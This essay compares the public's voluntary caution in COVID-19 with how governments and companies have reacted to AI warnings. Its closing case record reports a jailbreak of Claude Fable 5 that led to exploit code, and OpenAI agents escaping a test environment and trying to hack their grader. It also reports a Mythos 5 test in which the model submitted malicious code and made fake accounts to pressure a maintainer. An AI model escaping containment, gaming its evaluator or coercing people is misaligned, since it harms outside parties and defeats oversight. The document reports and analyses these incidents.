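In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2020) measured how much of the fall in visits to American businesses in the spring of 2020 was voluntary. Using phone location records for about 2.25 million businesses, they found that visits fell by 60 percentage points. To separate out the effect of legal orders, they compared businesses in the same commuting area that were under different rules. The Quad Cities, for example, lie on both sides of the Mississippi, and the Illinois side had a stay-at-home order while the Iowa side never did. People on both sides followed the same news and faced much the same epidemic, so the difference in visits gives an estimate of the order's effect.

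Lockdown orders explained only 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits to businesses fell. Visits had begun to fall before the orders came, and they fell further in counties that had reported more deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones, as people do when they fear infection. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only a little.

Comparing two sides of a state border probably understates the effect of lockdown orders somewhat. A lockdown in New York or California was national news and may have frightened people in places that had no lockdown. The comparison misses this effect because both sides heard the news. Visits to shops are also only a rough guide to infections. Still, these problems can't easily explain the gap between 7 and 60, which fits the voluntary caution in Sweden.

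Toby Wise and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 1,600 Americans in the week when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic. How likely people thought they were to be infected was the best predictor of whether they washed their hands and kept their distance. How severe they expected the illness to be was a weaker predictor. Sarah Dryhurst and colleagues (2020) surveyed ten countries and found that people who had some direct experience of the virus saw it as a greater risk, and that people who saw a greater risk took more precautions. These are correlations, and cautious people may simply report both more risk and more precautions.

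The reaction was uneven, and only part of it lasted. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) followed 14 countries from March to December 2020 and found that people gradually kept less distance from others but wore masks more. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, while avoiding friends gets harder over time. In the United States, the reaction also differed by party. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) used data from about 15 million phones a day and found 14 percent less physical distancing in counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 than in those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap grew over the spring and remained after they allowed for differences in local orders.

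The danger of COVID-19 was unusually easy to feel. Newspapers printed the number of deaths every day, and anyone could catch the disease at the supermarket. Everyone had been ill before, and everyone could do something about the danger, even if it was only washing their hands. The danger from a misaligned AI system has none of these features. The AI harms that people notice are lost jobs, faked videos and bad advice. Public anger about those may well produce laws, but the laws would target those harms and might do little about loss of control.

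### Worried about AI, and more worried about other things

Four American polls give a fair picture of public opinion before September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. They come from Gallup, the Pew Research Center, NBC News and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
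| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never |
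| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do the risks of AI outweigh the benefits? | 57% risks, 34% benefits |

The wording matters, especially for the two largest majorities. Few people will say they want a technology before anyone has shown it to be safe, and Gallup's question mentions no drawback to safety except some delay. Pew's question is the most neutral of the four, but Pew asks about AI in daily life, so someone who dislikes customer-service chatbots counts as concerned along with someone who fears extinction.

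Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in spring 2025, and in the median country 34 percent were more concerned than excited. In South Korea, which had one of the best early responses to COVID-19, the figure was 16 percent. If governments act because of strong public concern, the first countries to act on AI would differ from the first to act on the virus.

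People can be concerned about AI without treating it as a priority. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list of answers. In 2025 the leading answers were the government, the economy and immigration, and hardly anyone named AI. It is easy to say yes to a pollster who asks about concern over AI, and a person can be concerned about twenty things at once, but naming AI as the most important problem means ranking it above problems such as food prices. Politicians give more weight to what people rank first, because a voter who is concerned about AI but votes on the economy gives them little reason to confront a rich industry.

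Priorities can change fast, however. The share of Americans who named the coronavirus as the most important problem rose from 13 percent in early March 2020 to 45 percent a month later. Nobody could have predicted that jump from polls taken in January, so AI's low rank today is poor evidence of where it would rank in the week after a disaster.

Polls are a weak guide to behaviour in an emergency for other reasons too. People answer them calmly, about a situation they have never been in, and they don't know how they will behave. Experts don't know either, as Britain's behavioural advisers found in 2020. Polls also can't show whether people would still support a slowdown after losing tools they rely on at work, or whether opinion would stay united. In Pew's 2025 survey, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI, at 50 and 51 percent. That is encouraging, but opinion could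 still divide along party lines, as it did over COVID-19.

Public fear of AI also changes nothing until a legislature, a regulator or a company acts on it, and polls that measure the fear don't measure how long that takes.

### "Think back to February 2020"

Shumer's essay comparing AI to the early pandemic was an attempt to turn concern into action. Shumer thought people were still in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

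His evidence came mostly from his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it built and tested. He expected similar changes in law, finance, medicine and other office work within one to five years. He blamed the public's complacency partly on the free versions of AI products, which he said were more than a year behind the paid ones. Developers and their paying customers see AI's newest abilities first, and others may judge the technology by an old version. People in the places worst hit by the virus also saw the danger before others did, but news of the deaths spread quickly.

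The comparison led to modest advice. Shumer told readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, practise with it for an hour a day, save money, avoid new debts and rethink what they tell their children about careers. He also told them to hurry, because the advantage of being early would disappear once everyone had caught on. In the version that Fortune published, he asked nothing of governments. Frightened readers who follow this advice help AI spread faster by buying subscriptions, which is nearly the opposite of what happened in 2020, when people who feared the virus stayed at home and slowed its spread.

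Chilson and Frazier of the Abundance Institute, who criticised Shumer's essay, thought that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, whatever he intended. Shumer had said afterwards that he hadn't meant to scare anyone. In their view, he was encouraging the kind of panicked, protective behaviour that was misjudged even in the pandemic. They would rather he had promoted laws like Montana's, which limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computing, or a tax credit for companies that train their workers to use AI.

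They and Shumer disagree less than the tone suggests, since both want people to use AI more. Neither side offered evidence about how the comparison affects readers. It plainly gets attention, but the essay is about jobs, and it shows how easily a warning in the language of a pandemic can lead people to prepare for themselves without affecting how safely anyone builds AI.

### Would a disaster change anything?

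Many people who doubt that arguments will persuade others to act put their hopes in a warning shot, a limited failure or disaster that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that one would change much, citing the pandemic as his main evidence.

Early in 2021 Soares urged people who worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He thought a ban on the dangerous kind should be far easier to get than any serious restriction on AI. Fairly few researchers wanted to do the work, often with public money, and no large industry depended on it. The world had also just been through a pandemic. Yet by 2022 there was no global ban, and the US government was still funding such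 research. He argued that anyone who expects governments to respond sensibly after an AI disaster has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence next time.

Some of his critics answered that governments are good at some things and bad at others, and that the pandemic is a single case. They pointed to the repair of computers before the year 2000, the American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and destroy their nuclear weapons, and the search for dangerous asteroids. Others were less reassured by past successes. Governments have banned chemical weapons and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but they argued that these bans were easy because armies had found the weapons less useful than they hoped and industry could replace the gases. On this view, AI would be harder to ban because so many people want it.

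A participant who knew the American budget fight said that about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in President Biden's spending plans was dropped during the negotiations. The money had supporters inside the administration but hardly any among voters. This suggests that it was lost partly for lack of public pressure, which people can try to supply. A British participant had the opposite experience to Soares's and came away thinking that pandemic policy was easy to influence and that few people were trying.

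The test was also less clear-cut than Soares suggested. Nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory, and if it didn't, the pandemic was not a direct warning about laboratory experiments. The United States halted federal funding for such experiments in 2025, after years of argument about the virus's origin. The halt is evidence that governments sometimes react, but it does little to show that they react in time, because the 36-month deadline in the worked example would have passed long before.

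The strongest statement of the other side is *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* (2022), by the pseudonymous lc. It argues that people react differently to natural and man-made disasters. They don't really expect their government to prevent a pandemic, but they have almost no tolerance for a nuclear meltdown, because they think it should never happen and that somebody must be to blame. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no immediate deaths but led to much stricter regulation.

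In lc's scenario, a large technology company releases an AI agent that customers install in household devices, infrastructure and military equipment. A group of these agents openly turns on people and kills many of them. The company's name is on the product, so grieving people have a clear target for their anger. Politicians compete to condemn the industry, the company closes its AI research, and Congress creates an agency similar to the FDA. The rules might be no stricter than those for biotechnology, or as strict as those for a new kind of nuclear reactor.

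This is plausible for the disaster it describes, because it would be very easy to assign blame. One reader imagined a case where that is harder, in which a nuclear warhead goes off in a city. Some experts suspect that an AI system hacked the controls, others blame human hackers or terrorists, and the government gives its own account. A year later the evidence points to AI, but the public has lost interest and nobody knows which system was responsible. The argument over the origin of COVID-19 has gone much the same way. Another reader agreed that a large disaster would bring strong rules, but thought small disasters were more likely, since weaker systems would cause them, and doubted that a small one would be enough to bring such rules.

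The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks. Before the accident, American utilities had already cut their orders for new reactors to a handful a year, mainly because of cost and slower growth in electricity demand. The strict rules applied to civilian power stations, while governments kept building nuclear weapons. An AI disaster could similarly lead governments to regulate companies strictly while placing few limits on their armies.

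Even lc expected a disaster only to slow research down, not to make governments handle alignment well. lc and Soares therefore disagree less than the title suggests. Soares asks whether a warning shot would lead to a solution, and a clumsy law that delays everyone by a few years is not one. But delay has some value if researchers use the time. A disaster could also affect companies directly, even if governments respond badly, by making staff more worried and safety methods easier to get adopted.

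Matthew Barnett thinks serious AI regulation may not require a disaster. In one of the stories he criticised in 2023, somebody uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and news coverage fades as quickly as it does after an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect them to keep getting worse, whereas they would see an AI attack as the start of something worse. Barnett agreed and gave three reasons for expecting serious regulation by default: people often listen to informed experts, AI capabilities will grow visibly over years, and people naturally care about not being killed by machines.

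The argument depends mostly on the second reason, which fails if developers keep the most capable systems to themselves or if the dangerous behaviour stays hidden in testing. The evidence he had in 2023 was also mostly of attention, which is much easier to get than a law that costs somebody money. Still, he has a good point against Soares, because the forecast of total indifference has already proved wrong.

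### When a crisis leads to cooperation

A strong reaction in one country would do limited good if dangerous systems could still come from another. In a March 2026 paper, Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, examined when a crisis makes governments cooperate by comparing the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19.

The financial crisis produced the most lasting institutions. Every major economy was in trouble at once, experts broadly agreed on how the trouble was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries had the power to act quickly. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for managing the crisis, and new rules required banks to hold more capital. Nearly all of this built on bodies that already existed. The crisis also hit poorer countries, but they had little say in the rules.

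WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Security companies and a new government cyber centre shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web address. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but very little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for making changes.

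COVID-19 is the paper's example of failure. It had the scale and urgency to force countries together, but they quarrelled over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed one another. Trust in experts became a political matter, and WHO had no power to enforce anything. From these cases Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting cooperation when four things hold:

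- the problem is clear and nobody can deny it
- it harms all the major powers about equally
- it falls in a field where people already accept technical experts, such as finance or cyber security
- institutions for coordinating a response already exist

Three cases are very few, and the researchers drew the conditions from the same crises the conditions are supposed to explain. The third and fourth conditions are the most convincing, because the contrast between central banks and WHO is so large. The second is harder to judge, because the virus did threaten every major power, and the problem seems to have been the argument about blame more than any real difference in harm.

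This account conflicts with lc's over the effect of blame. A guilty company makes a national crackdown more likely, since voters know whom to punish. But it may make an international agreement less likely, especially if the company is American and the victims are Chinese, or the other way round. If both are right, the disasters most likely to produce a national crackdown would be the least likely to produce an international agreement. An accident that struck banks or power grids in several rival countries at once, with no obvious culprit, would be better for diplomacy, but experts would argue about it for a year.

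Chatham House also warns that the opportunity passes as attention moves on, interest groups reorganise, and another crisis takes over. Governments that want to use an AI disaster to reach an agreement therefore need to have drafted most of it beforehand.

### The fear of overreaction

Some writers instead think the pandemic showed how easily alarm leads to bad policy, and that the same is about to happen with AI. The comparison appeared in several places within days of AI executives asking for regulation in September 2026. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package*, saw another panic that would give elites more control, and The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) called for a pause on the panic instead of on AI. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* listed the pandemic among the "existential risks" that experts had managed badly.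 The medical historian Mark Honigsbaum was more torn. In *Regulate or die!* (2026), he likened the AI warnings to the older dispute over gain-of-function experiments and asked whether the warnings were overblown.

One version of the argument is that prophets of doom are usually wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites failed forecasts of famine and overpopulation, and a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. It says COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that is the official count, which misses a great many deaths. The estimates of excess deaths that Chatham House cites run from 19.2 to 36.3 million. By those estimates the forecast was about right, even with lockdowns and vaccines. The year 2000 computer problem isn't a clear false alarm either, because programmers spent years fixing it, although countries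 that did much less also had few failures.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough to deal with threats from AI. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and rarely agrees with Trump, had both just said something similar. Lind thinks comprehensive AI laws are a mistake because AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and each needs its own rules. He doesn't favour letting the industry regulate itself either.

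That is sensible for most of the harm AI does today, because a hospital regulator knows more about bad medical advice than a new AI ministry would. But the laws he relies on mostly punish a company after its product has hurt someone, so this approach is subject to the same conditions as other reactive policy. It also doesn't obviously cover dangers that come from the general system itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

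The fullest argument from the pandemic is Roger Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* (January 2026), published by the Brownstone Institute, which opponents of lockdowns founded. Bate used to think that fears of new technology always fade, as they did with railways and bicycles. The pandemic changed his mind about institutions. He saw governments act on worst-case models, treat critics as immoral and rarely admit mistakes. He attributes this to institutions rewarding confidence much more than humility, rather than to foolish experts. The effect is strongest, he argues, when people believe that everything is at stake, because admitting an error is most damaging then.

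Bate sees the same thing beginning with AI, as people use the possibility of a terrorist or rogue state getting hold of a dangerous system to justify central control over computing, research and information. He argues that a private company that makes a mistake faces lawsuits, competitors and a damaged reputation, while a government can call its mistake a necessity and keep the details secret. He thinks only governments have the power to restrain AI, but they are the bodies he least trusts to use that power with restraint and give it back. He takes the risks of AI itself seriously, and considers institutional failure a danger of the same order.

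Governments did close schools without weighing the harm, and they were slow to learn from it. But the claim that institutions rarely give up emergency powers fits the pandemic less well. Britain lifted its restrictions, and in the United States at least 26 states had passed laws limiting public health powers by September 2021, according to Kaiser Health News. Officials lost most of the authority they gained in 2020, and in some places they ended up with less than they had before. Overreaching did have consequences, but much of the damage was lost trust, which will make the next emergency harder to manage.

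His contrast between companies and governments also fails in the most serious cases. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company only up to the company's value, so it adds no deterrent for harm beyond that value or for a failure that would leave nobody able to sue. He still has a strong case for writing AI restrictions with end dates, published evidence and a duty to review them, and advocates of restriction would give up very little by accepting these terms.

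Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks people in her own circle worry far too much about overreaction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that regulating too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating too little. If a halt did a hundredth as much damage as a catastrophe, it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but people disagree about the inputs. Bate would say that permanent emergency government is itself a catastrophe, and others doubt that a halt in a few countries would cut the chance by even that much.

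Grace also thinks a halt would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares refusing a halt for fear that it would last too long to being on fire and turning down help for fear of never getting warm again. Nuclear power is a possible counterexample, because the United States largely stopped building new reactors for decades. But utilities could burn coal and gas instead. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, it will have no such easy substitute, and many people will want it back.

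Finally, she disagrees with some of her colleagues, who talk as if involving the public would be reckless. She doesn't think it is very dangerous. Barnett, by contrast, preferred careful work with experts to broad campaigns because his main fear was crude regulation. His example was the 1998 US copyright law, which made it illegal to break digital locks even when nobody copied anything unlawfully.

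People's behaviour in 2020 mostly supports Grace's view. The public was more sensible than the experts expected, took precautions roughly in proportion to the local danger and put up with a great deal, but it also divided by party within weeks. Concern about AI hasn't divided that way yet, so people who want to involve the public have a reason to do it before an emergency, while Republicans and Democrats can still interpret a warning the same way.

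## Case record: how governments and companies have reacted to AI warnings

Governments and companies have been reacting to AI warnings since the end of 2022, and their reactions are the most direct test so far of reactive policy on AI. The table lists the main cases up to early December 2026. The lag is the time from the warning to the date a measure took effect or a promise was made.

| Warning | Response | Lag | Binding? | Did it last? |
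|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Safety promises by seven US companies, 21 July 2023 | 8 months | No | No means of enforcement |
| ChatGPT | US executive order, 30 October 2023 | 11 months | In part | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Bletchley summit, 1–2 November 2023 | 11 months | No | The institutes founded around it survive |
| ChatGPT | EU rules for general-purpose models, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 44 months | Yes | In force |
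| AI's growing skill at hacking, spring 2026 | US executive order, 2 June 2026 | No clear start | Not on developers | In force |
| A way round Claude Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | US export controls, 12 June 2026 | Days | Yes | Lifted 30 June |
| AI agents' attacks on outside systems, July 2026 | Company heads' call for a slowdown, 12 September 2026 | About 2 months | No | Little action yet |
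| Agents' attacks | White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months | No | First deadlines 31 December |
| Agents' attacks | EU investigations, planned for December 2026 | About 5 months | Yes | Not yet open |
| No particular incident | Anthropic's training delay, announced 30 November 2026 | None to measure | No | Due to end in January 2027 |

### After ChatGPT

The chatbot ChatGPT did little harm when OpenAI released it, but it showed millions of people how far AI had come. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, but no major developer did. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

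The US government began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. President Biden met the heads of four of them in May, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July, seven companies promised to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and eight more joined in September. Some of the promises involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller, who reported on the July announcement, noted that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

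Biden's executive order of 30 October went further, requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office.

Britain lifted its last pandemic restrictions after vaccines and a milder variant had reduced the danger, whereas the American AI order ended because the presidency changed hands, while AI was becoming more capable. In 2026, without another way to monitor the most powerful models, the new administration went back to asking developers for early access to them, this time on a voluntary basis. This weakens a possible defense of the revocation, which is that none of the disasters the order anticipated had happened and that dropping unnecessary rules is part of trial and error.

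Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but took on no obligations. Political interest in safety had faded by February 2025, when the summit met in Paris as the AI Action Summit and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

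The organisations founded around the summit lasted better. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test AI models, and both institutes have survived a change of government and a change of name. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. South Korea's lasting gain from MERS was similarly a set of working systems that officials could use in the next outbreak.

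The EU's process was the slowest, but it produced the strongest rules. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and after ChatGPT's release lawmakers added requirements for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The requirements applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported when the powers began.

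That was 44 months after ChatGPT's release, even though the EU had a draft law before the warning. At METR's doubling time for models since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about a thousandfold in those months. Counting from the March 2023 call for a pause would shorten the lag by less than four months.

American states have also passed laws, including California's 2025 law on reporting serious incidents. But the federal government has been trying to limit what states can do. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a briefing by the law firm Lathrop GPM, describes a December 2025 order on federal pre-emption, meaning that federal policy would override state AI laws.

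### The nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In the spring of 2026, American officials became more concerned about AI systems that could find and exploit flaws in software. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed one on 2 June. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR called the final order scaled back, but Lennett, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), found it nearly identical to the shelved draft.

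The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking skills. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under a separate clause the section creates no authority for compulsory licensing or advance approval of models.

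Ten days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

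Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Its briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also says that a US official confirmed the directive.

The directive did not detail the government's concern, but Anthropic later gave the background in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code.

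To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for its tests. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a nineteen-day absence.

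Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the problem as minor. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reported that a single filter was enough to end the dispute, which supports the view that the problem was narrow. If other models could do the same thing, the directive was quick and costly but left most of the supposed danger in place, much like the late travel bans against Omicron.

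The government was able to act within three days of the model's release because export controls already existed and no new law was needed. But those controls were designed to keep goods and technology from foreigners, so the directive was based on nationality rather than on how dangerous a use was.

There was also no agreed threshold for acting. Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little effort an attack takes, and how easy they are to discover. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right.

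Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In practice, the government had required its approval for a model less than a month after an order that gave it no power to do so. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear and public rules.

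### A summer of escaped agents

The warnings in July were more serious because the AI systems themselves misbehaved, without anyone asking them to do harm. In what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment. (Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers.) *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), an industry newsletter, reports that the agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small.

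A test at the UK AI Security Institute also went wrong that month. Staff were running Mythos 5 with an internet connection and without its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm and published a detailed investigation in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When the institute's researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

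Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Publishing a detailed account within about three months was still quick. By comparison, the UK's pandemic inquiry did not publish its report on the government's 2020 decisions until November 2025.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter is more informative than general public concern because employees can see systems that outsiders can't, but it did not require anyone to act.

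The White House met leading AI companies on 4 August to discuss the voluntary review of new models. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the meeting to the recent incidents. But the June order had already given officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework for this review, so the meeting would probably have happened at about that time anyway.

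The administration kept the framework private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some of the hacking tests have to stay secret because publishing them would help attackers. But outsiders can't point out mistakes in rules they haven't seen, which removes much of the benefit of trial and error.

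### The companies ask to be slowed down

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. According to Parekh, Amodei's reasons were that AI systems had begun to build their successors and that a more capable group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could do far more damage. He predicted that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

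Amodei's plan had three stages. Anthropic would start by giving outside evaluators desks, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. The United States would then regulate all its leading developers, so that none lost business by being careful. Finally, governments would seek international limits, although he thought a complete pause was unlikely soon.

This reaction was much stronger than people who expect warnings to be ignored would have predicted. Within about two months, the heads of four rival developers had asked for restraint, partly because of an incident that injured nobody. But agreeing in public is easy, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quoted an expert who thought an agreement might be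 harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

A few actions did follow. Anthropic gave METR the access it needed for its October assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay didn't deprive it of money to develop stronger models.

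### The White House Accord

The administration's main answer came on 29 September, in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now its term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it, promising internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the promises include working to ensure that AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a direct response to the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported.

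Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as making industry self-regulation official. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The Accord leaves room for later laws.

It took two more months to set dates. Trump announced a task force on 4 October, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported, and the task force adopted its charter in the middle of the month. On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the companies. The details are in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

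- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same January date, each will aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance.

The audits have no deadline. In 2023 the companies promised outside oversight without settling who would provide it, and more than three years later they had only promised to hire someone. Setting a date for the controls is an improvement, because the public can check whether a company has missed it. But the companies have until about six months after the July incidents to put in place the controls meant to prevent a repeat. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would triple in that period.

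The EU may be the first to use legal powers in response to the same incidents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover this kind of testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers would not apply to a model that causes harm before it is put on the market.

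### How much time a company's delay buys

Anthropic has done the most to slow its own development. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

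The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these steps would gain. Its median estimate, given in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The gain is small because researchers can keep finding better methods while the training run waits.

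The 14-day wait looks more useful, because it slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading US developers. On the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

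These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland and his colleagues also favour a full pause in AI research and an international agreement, so they may tend to find smaller steps inadequate. Still, it makes sense that postponing one training run would gain much less than six weeks, which is a reason for caution in judging any voluntary measure by its announced length.

### Quicker to notice, slower to compel

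In 2020 most Western governments acted firmly only when sick people were filling their hospitals. Governments and companies have reacted to AI after a popular chatbot, a jailbreak and incidents that did little damage. This is encouraging for reactive policy, because a response that starts while failures are small has more time to work.

However, it depends on companies promptly reporting their own failures. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the first usable warning came before July, and the lag was longer than the table shows.

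In March 2020, Britain moved within one week from advising people to stay apart to ordering them to stay at home. In the United States, general safety rules for AI developers moved in the opposite direction, from a partly binding order in 2023 to a voluntary agreement in 2026. Sweden's experience with voluntary caution offers little reassurance about AI, because an AI company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

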